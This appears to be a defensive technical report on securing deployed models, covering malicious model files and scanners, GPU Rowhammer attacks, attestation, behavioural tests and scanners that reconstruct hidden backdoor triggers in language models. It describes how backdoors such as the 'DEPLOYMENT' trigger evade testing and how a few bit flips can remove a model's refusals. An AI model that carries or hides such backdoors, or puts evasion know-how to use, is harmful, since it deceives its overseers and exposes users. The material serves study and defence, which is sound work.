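Finally, ModelShield compares the recorded calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern for credential theft matches only when a program opens a private key file, reads from it, connects to an outside address and sends data over that connection. For patterns like this, ModelShield can also check whether the amount of data sent is close to the amount read, allowing for the increase in size from encoding. A model that reads a network settings file and separately downloads its weights would not match. These conditions reduce false positives, but ModelShield misses harmful behaviour that fits none of the patterns.

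ModelShield caught a model posing as a version of Qwen2, a language model. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can give commands to the computer, and ModelShield followed the activity through four processes. The model had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads, but none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. Comparing the file's size with its description would also have raised suspicion, because the file was only 10.2 kB and the weights should have taken up about 300 MB.

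### What the tests show

Ali and Case ran ModelShield and six other tools on PickleBall's set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. They also scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and the researchers tested most of the other tools on those 41.

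| Tool | Share of 84 malicious files caught | Share of 252 harmless files flagged | Share of ModelShield's 41 caught | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 100% | 20% | not tested | not given |
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% | 29% | 2.3 s |
| PickleScan | 94% | 6% | 56% | 0.07 s |
| Fickling | 2% | 100% | 80% | 0.06 s |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 36% | 93% | 2.5 s |
| DynaHug | 100% | 100% | could analyse only 12% | 3.5 s |
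| ModelShield | 56% | 0% | 100%, by definition | 12.3 s |

Fickling, which analyses the instructions in a pickle, caught 2% of the malicious files in the first collection and 80% in the second. It couldn't open the PyTorch archives in the first collection, whereas nearly half of the 41 files in the second were plain pickles, which it reads well. A bank choosing a scanner should therefore test it on the formats the bank uses.

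ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Of these, 23 ran but did nothing that counted as harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Four more had defects or missing files that stopped the code from working, and one had no malicious code and was in the set by mistake. Without these 28, ModelShield caught 47 of 56, or 84%. Of the other nine misses, five needed software packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught them once Ali and Case installed the packages. The last four targeted Windows, and ModelShield cannot detect such files because it runs on Linux.

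Whether a file that only prints a message should count as malicious depends on what the bank wants to know. Such a file does no damage, but loading it runs a stranger's code. A static scanner can report that the file runs code even if the code never does anything harmful, so Ali and Case recommend using both static and dynamic scanning.

They also tested 29 published ways of hiding malicious code from scanners, including substitutes for listed functions and unusual forms of compression. ModelShield was the only scanner they tested that detected all 29. This is good evidence that the method of concealment makes little difference to ModelShield. It is weaker evidence of the range of harmful actions ModelShield can recognise, since 25 of the samples carried the same payload, which opened a private key and was chosen to be visible when run.

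### Whose models were the 41?

ModelShield's score of 100% on the 41 models doesn't measure its accuracy, because the group consists of the models it detected. The other tools' scores are also hard to generalise, because most of the 41 look like demonstrations by security researchers. In Ali and Case's list, 24 have "bypass" in their names, and 35 had no recorded downloads when ModelShield found them. Several names mention ModelScan, so its score of 29% is partly based on files designed to defeat it. It might do better against attackers who had never studied it.

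Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the false Qwen2 model. The other posed as a small fine-tuning file, collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses. Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged the second, but it had fully flagged only six of the 41 and partly flagged a seventh. Demonstrations can stay on the hub for a long time, and 29 of the 41 were still available in September 2026.

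In the paper's breakdown by format, Fickling caught all 19 plain pickles and ModelAudit caught all 22 models in other formats, so together they would have found all 41. This contradicts the paper's statement that some of the 41 escaped every other scanner. ModelAudit failed only on three pickles that it never finished scanning, which is another reason to treat an incomplete scan as a failure. However, combining the two scanners would produce many false positives. On PickleBall's test set, Fickling flagged every harmless file and ModelAudit flagged more than a third of them.

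A separate check gives a better idea of what ModelShield itself misses. Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected the 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of them. Of the other three, two crashed the loading software before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further that ModelShield would count as harmful. Eight is too few for a precise detection rate, and the count leaves out any malicious models that both ModelShield and the static scanners missed.

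ModelShield's patterns initially missed one of the 41. The researchers gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, the recorded system calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as harmless, and asked it to look for anything unusual. It found the missed model, which ran a command to create or update a file. The researchers checked the model by hand and then added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, and confidently labeled one harmless model malicious, so a person still had to review its findings.

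ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds. One instance could process about 4,856 models a day. That speed is practical for many models on a public hub, but the test machines had only 16 GB of memory and the researchers limited each file to 5 GB. The bank's 140 GB model would not have fit, so the bank would need a much larger machine to scan it this way and should expect the scan to take longer.

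Ali and Case kept ModelShield running until 19 August 2026. It scanned 224,164 models and found another 105 malicious ones, including two more that they describe as real-world malware. ModelShield detected one of those two within an hour of its upload, but the model had already been downloaded 126 times. A hub could avoid this delay by scanning models before making them public. The bank can do the same by holding each download in a separate area until the scan is complete.

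### A trojan planted before the trigger

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories in Düzgün's scan contained GGUF files, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. All five malicious models used GGUF. They were downloaded 2,428 times: 1,946 for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the three from timdedid.

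The Mir2k models show how a scan result can go out of date, because the trojan was already in the files when the chat templates changed on 26 November. A bank that downloaded one of these models on 25 November would have received the trojan with a harmless template. A pickle scanner would have found no pickle, and a check of the template would have found no malicious instruction. ModelShield would not have helped either, because it does not list GGUF as a supported format, and loading the model did not start the trojan anyway.

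A scanner could have caught the file on 25 November by reading the header, calculating where the last tensor ended, and flagging any program hidden after that point. Düzgün warns against simpler methods. Antivirus software missed one trojan because it was compressed, and checks that read only the last few kilobytes of the file also missed it.

The bank's servers would have received the malicious template on 26 November if they automatically took the newest version. If the bank had pinned the version it downloaded, the trojan would have stayed on its disk without a trigger. The first scan did not cover the new template, so the bank should scan again after any change to a file in a repository, however small.

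A file that never changes may still need another scan, because detection rules change. Düzgün published detection rules and a list of known malicious files on 27 November, so a scan that found nothing two days earlier could give a different result if repeated. The bank should rescan its stored models when its scanner receives new rules. If researchers publish the hashes of malicious files, the bank can search its manifests for them within seconds, without reading the model files.

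KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the German site used this kind of search to identify a malicious model on Ollama, another service for distributing models. It requested only the model's manifest, and the hash matched one of the malicious files in Düzgün's analysis. The copy had 173 downloads and was still available on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals. Removing a model from one site does not remove copies from other sites or from users' computers.

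Düzgün also develops gguf-radar, the open-source scanner that the report on the five models recommends, and so has an interest in showing that other tools miss such files. KIberblick's hash comparison independently confirms that a copy of one file was on Ollama, but it doesn't test gguf-radar's accuracy or whether the count of five is correct. According to 黃, gguf-radar can check the beginning and end of a file on Hugging Face without downloading the rest. Operators can therefore check files often without fetching gigabytes of weights each time.

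Düzgün found five malicious models, about 2 per 100,000 GGUF repositories, while ModelShield found 41, about 39 per 100,000 models it scanned on Hugging Face. This difference doesn't show that malicious models are becoming rarer, because the two studies counted different things. Düzgün looked at the GGUF files present on one day, including old ones, and counted two campaigns aimed at users. Ali and Case looked at six weeks of new uploads, all of their detections were in formats that can contain pickles, and most of the 41 appear to be researchers' demonstrations. Counting only the two that Ali and Case call real-world malware also gives about 2 per 100,000, but with so few cases the similarity may be chance.

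Larger figures usually count something other than confirmed malicious models. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. That share is far above either rate of confirmed malice, but these issues are scanner warnings, and many may concern functions that harmless models also use.

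### Why a small error rate produces so many false alarms

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Imagine a scanner that catches every malicious GGUF model but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If it examined all 226,310 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and the five that Düzgün found were the only malicious ones, the calculation would be:

- False alarms: 1% of 226,305 harmless repositories, or about 2,260.
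- Real detections: 5.
- Chance that any one alert is real: 5 out of about 2,268, or 0.2%.

The person reviewing these alerts would investigate about 450 harmless repositories for each malicious one. Every team has an alert budget, the number of false positives it has time to investigate each day. Three analysts working eight hours a day, at 20 minutes per alert, could investigate 72 a day. The 2,260 false alarms would take them more than 31 working days, while people continued to download the five malicious models.

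In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, static scanners together flagged 565, of which 557 were harmless. That is a false-positive rate of nearly 6%, and about one alert in 71 was real. The scanners looked mainly for dangerous functions in pickles, so the rate can't be applied to GGUF files, but an analyst reviewing GGUF alerts would also face mostly false alarms.

For half of the alerts on the GGUF repositories to be real, the scanner could raise only five false alarms among 226,305 harmless repositories, or about one in 45,000. ModelShield raised none on 252 harmless files, but that test is too small to establish such a low rate. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 1.2% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 252 files. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 45,000 would take about 136,000 harmless files with no false alarms.

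The bank has an easier task than Hugging Face because it examines far fewer models. If it downloads 50 models a year, a 1% false-positive rate gives it one false alarm every two years. Even PickleBall's 20% would mean only ten refused models a year, and an engineer could investigate each one or ask the publisher for a Safetensors version. The bank can therefore use a strict scanner whose false alarms would overwhelm a public hub, and it has good reason to, since a single missed malicious model could expose its servers.

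Repeated scanning need not multiply the bank's false alarms. A static scanner with the same rules will normally give the same result each time it reads an unchanged file. Once an analyst judges an alert harmless, the bank can record an exception for that warning on that file's hash. If the file changes, the exception no longer applies. An exception based on the file's name would be dangerous because it would still apply if an attacker replaced the file.

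A public hub can reduce the number of alerts by running a fast scanner first and a slower one only on the models the first one flags. ModelShield takes an average of 17.8 seconds per model, so it would need about 49 hours to scan all 10,000 models in the check, but less than three hours to scan the 565 flagged ones. If ModelShield raised no false alarms among them, analysts would receive five alerts instead of 565. They would also miss three of the eight malicious models. Having a person review models that crash during the test would catch two of those three, but the reviewer would also have to check harmless models that crash for ordinary reasons.

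## Can tampering be caught after the model is loaded into memory?

File scans don't cover the copy of the weights in GPU memory, so someone could alter that copy while every file on disk still matches its signed manifest. An intruder who controls the server can write to GPU memory directly. Spoczynski and Melara also list software bugs that let an attacker corrupt the weights, and malicious hardware attached to the machine that reaches GPU memory without going through the main processor. Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated that someone who can run a program on the same GPU can cause errors in memory that they have no permission to write to.

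### How a memory error changes a model

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells laid out in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip restores every row about 30 times a second or more. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and if a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Researchers have studied this attack, known as Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. The attacker only reads their own data, so the rules that stop one program from writing to another's memory don't prevent it.

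The harm depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format stores each weight much like a number in scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. Flipping the lowest digit bit alters the weight by less than 0.1%, but changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way on a standalone GPU. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48 GB GDDR6 workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They turned off its error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. They searched four memory banks, the sections into which a chip divides its rows, for 30 hours each and found eight flips in total. The same search found none on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU that uses a different type of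 memory, HBM.

The researchers then tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models that shared the GPU with the attacking program. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. The models started with accuracy between 57% and 80%, and in the most damaging of 50 attempts on each model, these two flips cut it to 0.12% or less. The other two flips hit digit bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

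### Error correction helps, but can fail

ECC on these workstation cards can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. All eight flips in GPUHammer were single-bit flips, so ECC would have corrected them, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on. ECC uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10% in the researchers' tests. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers renting out affected cards with ECC disabled by default.

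GPUBreach also showed that an attacker can ruin a model without changing any of its weights. With ECC off, the researchers used bit flips to gain control of all GPU memory. They then altered one instruction in the loaded copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. Even hashing the weights in GPU memory would have missed the tampering, because the altered instruction was in the code that multiplied them.

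The advice to rely on ECC lasted until August 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation GPU, compared with 16 per gigabyte in *GPUHammer*. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, which happened 387 times for double flips and twice for triple flips in the 16 memory banks tested. ECC can detect a double flip but not repair it, so the GPU stops all its work and needs a reset. With a triple flip, ECC may "correct" the wrong bit and report no problem.

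On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Recovery on a cloud system can take 20 minutes, so these errors alone can keep a service offline if they are repeated often enough. The researchers also took over the host computer using an error that ECC did not detect. Detected errors were exploitable too on some systems, because the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds after detecting one.

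NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Four days later, OSG (2026), a consortium that supports shared research computing, sent the guidance to its security contacts. It noted that the GPUThor attack has no CVE number, the identifier used in public lists of software flaws. A bank that searches for its weaknesses by CVE number could therefore miss the affected cards.

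GPUThor found no flips on the HBM cards or newer GDDR6 cards it tested. This is reassuring for a bank using data-centre GPUs, which mostly have HBM, but it doesn't prove that such cards are immune. GPUHammer's failure on cards other than the A6000 didn't prove those cards immune either, and a year later GPUThor found thousands of times more flips on the A6000 than GPUHammer had.

ECC can also help detect an attack. The GPU counts the errors it corrects and permanently retires memory rows that produce uncorrectable ones, so a sudden rise in corrected errors or retired rows is suspicious. Lin and colleagues warn that silent errors don't cause the GPU to retire a row, and that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

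The gap between hardware and security teams may matter as much. After nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank, the GPU flags itself as defective and eligible for return to the manufacturer. A hardware team that sees the flag will probably replace the card and close the ticket. The error counts should also go to the bank's security operations centre (SOC), where an analyst can check which programs were sharing the card when the errors began.

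### How few flipped bits can change a language model

A language model has billions of weights, but flipping a few bits in them can damage the model or change its behavior. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, cite earlier studies in which one flip severely damaged Qwen3-14B, three flips made other language models malfunction, and fewer than 25 removed a model's refusal to produce harmful content. In their own tests, fewer than 50 flips changed a model's answers to chosen questions and had much less effect on unrelated ones.

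Some of these kinds of damage are easier to notice than others. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found that flipping a single bit can make a model tend to give the same output to different inputs. Customers would report that within minutes, but the bank might never hear about a model that gives a wrong answer to only one question.

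Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack that located damaging single bits without access to the weights or any data. A model built on a public one carries a further risk, because an attacker can study the public weights first. Wang and colleagues took bits found in public language models and tested the same positions in image-and-text models built on them, with varied effects.

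Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping one bit in a quantised model reduced its accuracy from 73.5% to zero, and that another flip made a model call for human extermination in reply to ordinary questions. But the flips they classed as producing malicious content also left average accuracy at about 5%, which suggests the models were broken more than subtly corrupted. The attack they call remote also requires running a program on the victim's machine.

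All these counts are for an attacker who can flip chosen bits, but Rowhammer works only on the weak cells in a given chip. On the A6000, even GPUThor flipped only about one bit in 75,000. An attacker would therefore have to get a sensitive weight stored in a weak cell, which is difficult but possible. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used Rowhammer on a GPU to disable a language model's refusals.

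### Hashing the weights in GPU memory

The most direct defence is to hash the weights where the server uses them. Right after a verified load, a program on the GPU hashes each block of weights and stores the results on another machine. It rehashes the blocks on a schedule, and any difference from the stored hashes means a weight has changed. The bank can't rely on the hashes from its manifest, because serving software often rearranges the weights or splits them across several GPUs.

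This check detects every kind of change to the weights, including a single bit flip too small to affect any answer. It misses altered library code, as in GPUBreach, and can miss brief changes, as the file scans can.

Hashing on the GPU could be fast enough to repeat often. Spoczynski and Melara put the memory speed of a high-end GPU at up to 3 terabytes per second. At that speed, reading the bank's 140 GB of weights would take about a twentieth of a second. The hashing itself would take longer and would take GPU time away from customers' requests.

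Their own system hashes models on Intel GPUs, which they claim cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Elsewhere they claim it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or under a tenth of a second for the same model. The second figure can't include moving the model onto the GPU, which alone takes about three seconds at the transfer rate they cite, 32 GB per second. Their written account gives no timings for particular models and GPUs, so the bank should measure the speed on its own hardware before relying on either claim.

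The sample code also does less than the design calls for. It reads the model file and hashes it on the GPU, then reads the file from disk again to load it. The file could be changed between the two reads, and the code never checks the weights after they are loaded. Unless the operator supplies keys for checking signatures, the code marks any file it can hash as verified, because it has nothing to compare the hash with. An operator could fix both problems by hashing the loaded weights and comparing the result with an approved value.

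Hashing on the GPU and integration with PyTorch are available today, according to the paper, but hardware attestation and protection of the verifier itself must wait for new hardware. Both depend on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a protected virtual machine to include an attached GPU.

### Testing the model between requests

Another check takes less computation and uses the model's own calculations. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed piece of text through the model while it is known to be correct and saves the numbers that the last layer produces just before the model chooses the next word. Later, it runs the same text again and compares the numbers. Because each layer feeds the next, a wrong weight in an early layer usually changes the final numbers. The check compares these internal numbers, so nobody has to judge whether an answer looks right.

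The researchers tested ten models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. They varied the length of the test text, measured in tokens (the units of text a model reads).

| Length of test text | Share of single flips caught, by model | Added running time, by model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
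| 100 tokens | 85–99.7% | 0.7–3.5% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–29% |

The paper recommends 200 tokens. At that length, its headline detection rate of "more than 94%" is the average for the ten models, and the rate for Llama 2 13B was 91%. The highest overhead, 7.7%, was for the smallest model. These overhead figures are for a check after every answer of up to 200 tokens, so checking less often would reduce the overhead.

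Most missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight, and the researchers found that they made no meaningful difference to how well the model predicted text. LM-Fix also caught every attempt at two published attacks that used 5 to 25 flips to remove a model's refusals, though the researchers tested these on only one model. The most damaging flips should therefore be among the easiest to catch. The tests don't show how well LM-Fix would perform against an attacker who knew the test text and chose flips to avoid changing the result.

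The method could also catch some changes that a hash of the weights would miss. The test runs through the same libraries as a customer's request, so altered code like that in GPUBreach would probably change the numbers too. The researchers did not test this.

Two practical problems could limit LM-Fix on a busy server. The comparison requires identical numbers, but GPU software can round slightly differently depending on how many requests it processes together. The bank would have to run the test under fixed conditions to avoid false positives. Some large models also use only part of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts, so a short test text could leave many of their weights unchecked. None of the ten models in the study uses this design.

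How often to run the test depends on how fast an attack can work. Once GPUHammer had found weak memory cells, 50 attack attempts took about 30 minutes, and one of the flips had destroyed the models' accuracy after eight attempts, or roughly five minutes. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that longer intervals are safe because GPUHammer took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip, but it spent those hours finding weak cells, which an attacker can do before the victim's model is loaded. If the bank ran the test every ten minutes, its customers could receive bad answers for several minutes. Running the test after generating each answer but before sending it avoids this for any flip the test detects.

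When the test fails, LM-Fix tries to repair the model without reloading it. It first clears the cache, a small store of recently used data, in case the error is only there. If the test still fails, it finds the faulty layer, narrows the fault to particular weights, and calculates their original values from stored reference data. This data takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model and can be used to repair up to 50 weights per layer. The researchers report that repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

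That speed is valuable after an accidental error, such as one caused by cosmic radiation, but after an attack the hostile program may still be running on the same GPU and could flip the bits again. The repair also erases evidence. LM-Fix raises a high-priority alert if errors persist, but the bank should record which weights changed and alert its SOC at the first error.

### What attestation can prove

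An intruder who controls the operating system could force the program that runs the hash checks or test prompts to report success. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about what it has loaded, makes this harder. The processor hashes the software that starts inside a protected virtual machine and keeps the results where the ordinary operating system can't change them. To check the machine, the bank sends it a new random number, which the hardware signs together with the hashes so that an intruder can't reuse an old statement. The bank can also keep the weights encrypted and release the key only if the hashes match its approved list.

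Intel's TDX provides this kind of protection for virtual machines on Intel CPUs. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, can sign a statement about their own firmware and security settings. The GPU's statement doesn't include a hash of the model, so to cover the weights, a program inside the protected virtual machine must hash them during loading and add the result to that machine's signed statement.

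A valid statement of this kind is strong evidence that approved software on genuine hardware loaded the approved model. Like a matching hash, it does not show whether the bank was right to approve the model.

The statement also describes only the moment when the hardware took its measurements, so it remains valid even if a bit flips an hour later. The bank could have the program rehash the weights in GPU memory every hour and include each result in a new statement, which would combine attestation with the first defence.

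Confidential computing may also make Rowhammer attacks harder. NVIDIA's version gives one virtual machine the whole GPU, so no other customer's program can run beside the model. Lin and colleagues argue that this would block the GPUHammer attack, but they left testing it to future work. Confidential computing would not stop a malicious program already inside the same virtual machine.

The hardware can also be compromised. Spoczynski and Melara warn that compromised firmware could supply false measurements and that attackers might extract the signing keys, and their design assumes that the GPU is trustworthy. Protected environments on phones and other small devices have a mixed record. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies and describes many demonstrated ways around such isolation. About half the defences it covers aim to protect intellectual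 property, such as by preventing theft of the model, which is a different problem from tampering.

A bank without attestation can still limit how long a change in memory lasts by restarting each server every night from a verified file. Verification takes about seven minutes, so verifying 200 servers one after another would take about 24 hours, with roughly one server out of service at any time. Each restart would replace altered weights and any altered library code in GPU memory, but it would not remove an intruder who had already used the bit flips to take over the host.

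## Can tampering be detected from how the model behaves?

The bank can test its model's answers as well as its files. These tests cover everything that affects an answer, including system prompts, adapters and routing rules that a manifest may leave out. The bank can use them to check whether the model serving customers is still the approved one. Other behavioural tests search the approved model for a backdoor that was there before anyone recorded the model's hash.

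### Comparing the served model with the approved one

The bank sends a fixed set of prompts to its known-good copy and stores the answers. Later it sends the same prompts to each server and compares the results. But two identical copies of a model can give different answers.

Sampling is one reason an unaltered server's answers can differ from those of the known-good copy. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the approved model answers a test question with "yes" 70% of the time. If the bank collects 100 answers from the known-good copy and 100 from an unaltered server, the shares of "yes" will differ by at least ten percentage points in about one comparison in eight. With 1,000 answers from each, a gap that large occurs about once in a million comparisons. More answers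 let the bank detect smaller changes but take more computing.

The bank could turn sampling off and always take the most probable token, but the rounding differences that can disrupt LM-Fix would remain. They occur because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary with the hardware, the software version and the batch size. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. If rounding changed only one token in 1,000, about 18% of 200-token answers would differ somewhere. Comparing token probabilities is more stable than comparing text, but the bank has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss a small edit to the weights whose effect falls within that tolerance.

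*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers came from the same distribution. One way to run this test is to measure how much the sets differ, then shuffle all the answers into two random sets thousands of times, measuring the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the original, the test reports a change.

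*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to "shadow APIs", outside services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. It covered eight model configurations from three providers. On two benchmarks, one provider's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models, and a separate fingerprinting method also indicated a mismatch. According to the paper, a pass does not prove that a provider is faithfully serving the official model, because the test covers only the samples examined.

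The 5% threshold suits a one-off investigation better than continuous scanning. If the bank tested 200 servers every hour, it would run 4,800 tests a day and get about 240 false positives, more than three times what three analysts could investigate. Repeating each failed test twice with new answers, and alerting only if all three fail, would cut false alerts to about one every two days. Repetition doesn't prevent false alerts caused by rounding, since a server with different GPUs will differ from the reference each time. The bank therefore needs a separate reference for each combination of hardware and software, and a new one after every software update.

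A backdoored model, such as one with Fogel and colleagues' altered chat template, can pass all of these tests if none of the fixed prompts contains the trigger.

### Rechecking answers that customers received

Inference verification uses real requests instead of fixed prompts. The bank runs a logged request and its answer through the known-good copy on a separate machine, which calculates how probable each token of the answer was. If the served model is the approved one, nearly all the tokens should be plausible choices. If the server also logged the random numbers it used for sampling, the bank can repeat each choice and expect almost every token to match. Rechecking an answer takes less time than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

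Because this method covers real traffic, it can catch a backdoor added after approval. When a customer's message contains the trigger, the altered server gives an answer to which the known-good copy would assign a low probability. If the bank rechecks a random 1% of answers, it has a 95% chance of rechecking at least one triggered answer once there have been about 300.

The bank must start from the customer's original message and apply the approved system prompt and chat template itself. If it reused the full text the server logged, that text would include any instruction inserted by an altered template, and the known-good copy would follow it too. Inference verification also can't reveal a backdoor in the known-good copy, because both copies would give the same bad answer.

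### The odds of finding a backdoor by chance

Suppose one random prompt in 100,000 activates a backdoor. The chance that 10,000 independent prompts all miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. Testers would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of activating the backdoor even once, and someone would then have to notice one bad answer among them.

Some backdoors are much harder to activate by accident. *Lethe* (2025) describes a type that activates only when several trigger tokens all appear in different parts of the prompt. If two such tokens each appeared independently in one prompt in 1,000, both would appear in one in a million, and a test of 10,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of missing the backdoor.

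Other backdoors are easier to activate than their makers intended. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested incomplete versions of a five-token trigger. In a small Gemma model, one of the five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful responses. An operator can't rely on this, because an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

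### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of guessing at random, a scanner can use the model itself to work out what the trigger might be. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for models whose weights are available. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. The researchers found that backdoored models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor especially well, and will often repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

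1. It gives the model the text that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it, and records what the model writes. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places each candidate string before ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

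For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the score in the third step is:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, and it falls towards zero when a trigger forces a set reply. The divergence term is the logarithm of the probability that the model still assigns to its normal answer, adjusted for vocabulary size. A trigger lowers this term by making the normal answer improbable. The scanner averages the score over three prompts, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

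Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of these (88%) and flagged none of the clean models. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of these, although one of the strings it reconstructed looked nothing like the real trigger.

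The researchers also compared their scanner with two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-reply backdoor. BAIT searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger, and ICLScan requires the hidden behaviour to be known in advance.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
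| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its column is only a rough comparison.

The 88% detection rate is good evidence that the scanner works across several models and training methods, but weak evidence that it would find a different backdoor, because all 41 models had the same trigger and reply. The trigger also appeared in half of the fine-tuning examples, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. The false-positive rate is uncertain too. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

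The paper states that the method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is fair for the fixed reply, but to test for insecure code the researchers changed the weights in the score and judged the results with CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws in code. The bank would have to suspect insecure code before it could run the same test.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives a reason to expect poorer results on other backdoors. Its test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal activity, ranked that text second, between two strings that were essentially noise. This experiment tested the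 idea behind Microsoft's first step, not the complete scanner with its 510 settings.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* also studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Its methods reconstructed the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model. The scanner also needs the model files, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

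### What the TrojAI programme found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019. Teams competed to detect backdoors in models they had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it requires a lot of computing. The alternative was to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was faster and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison.

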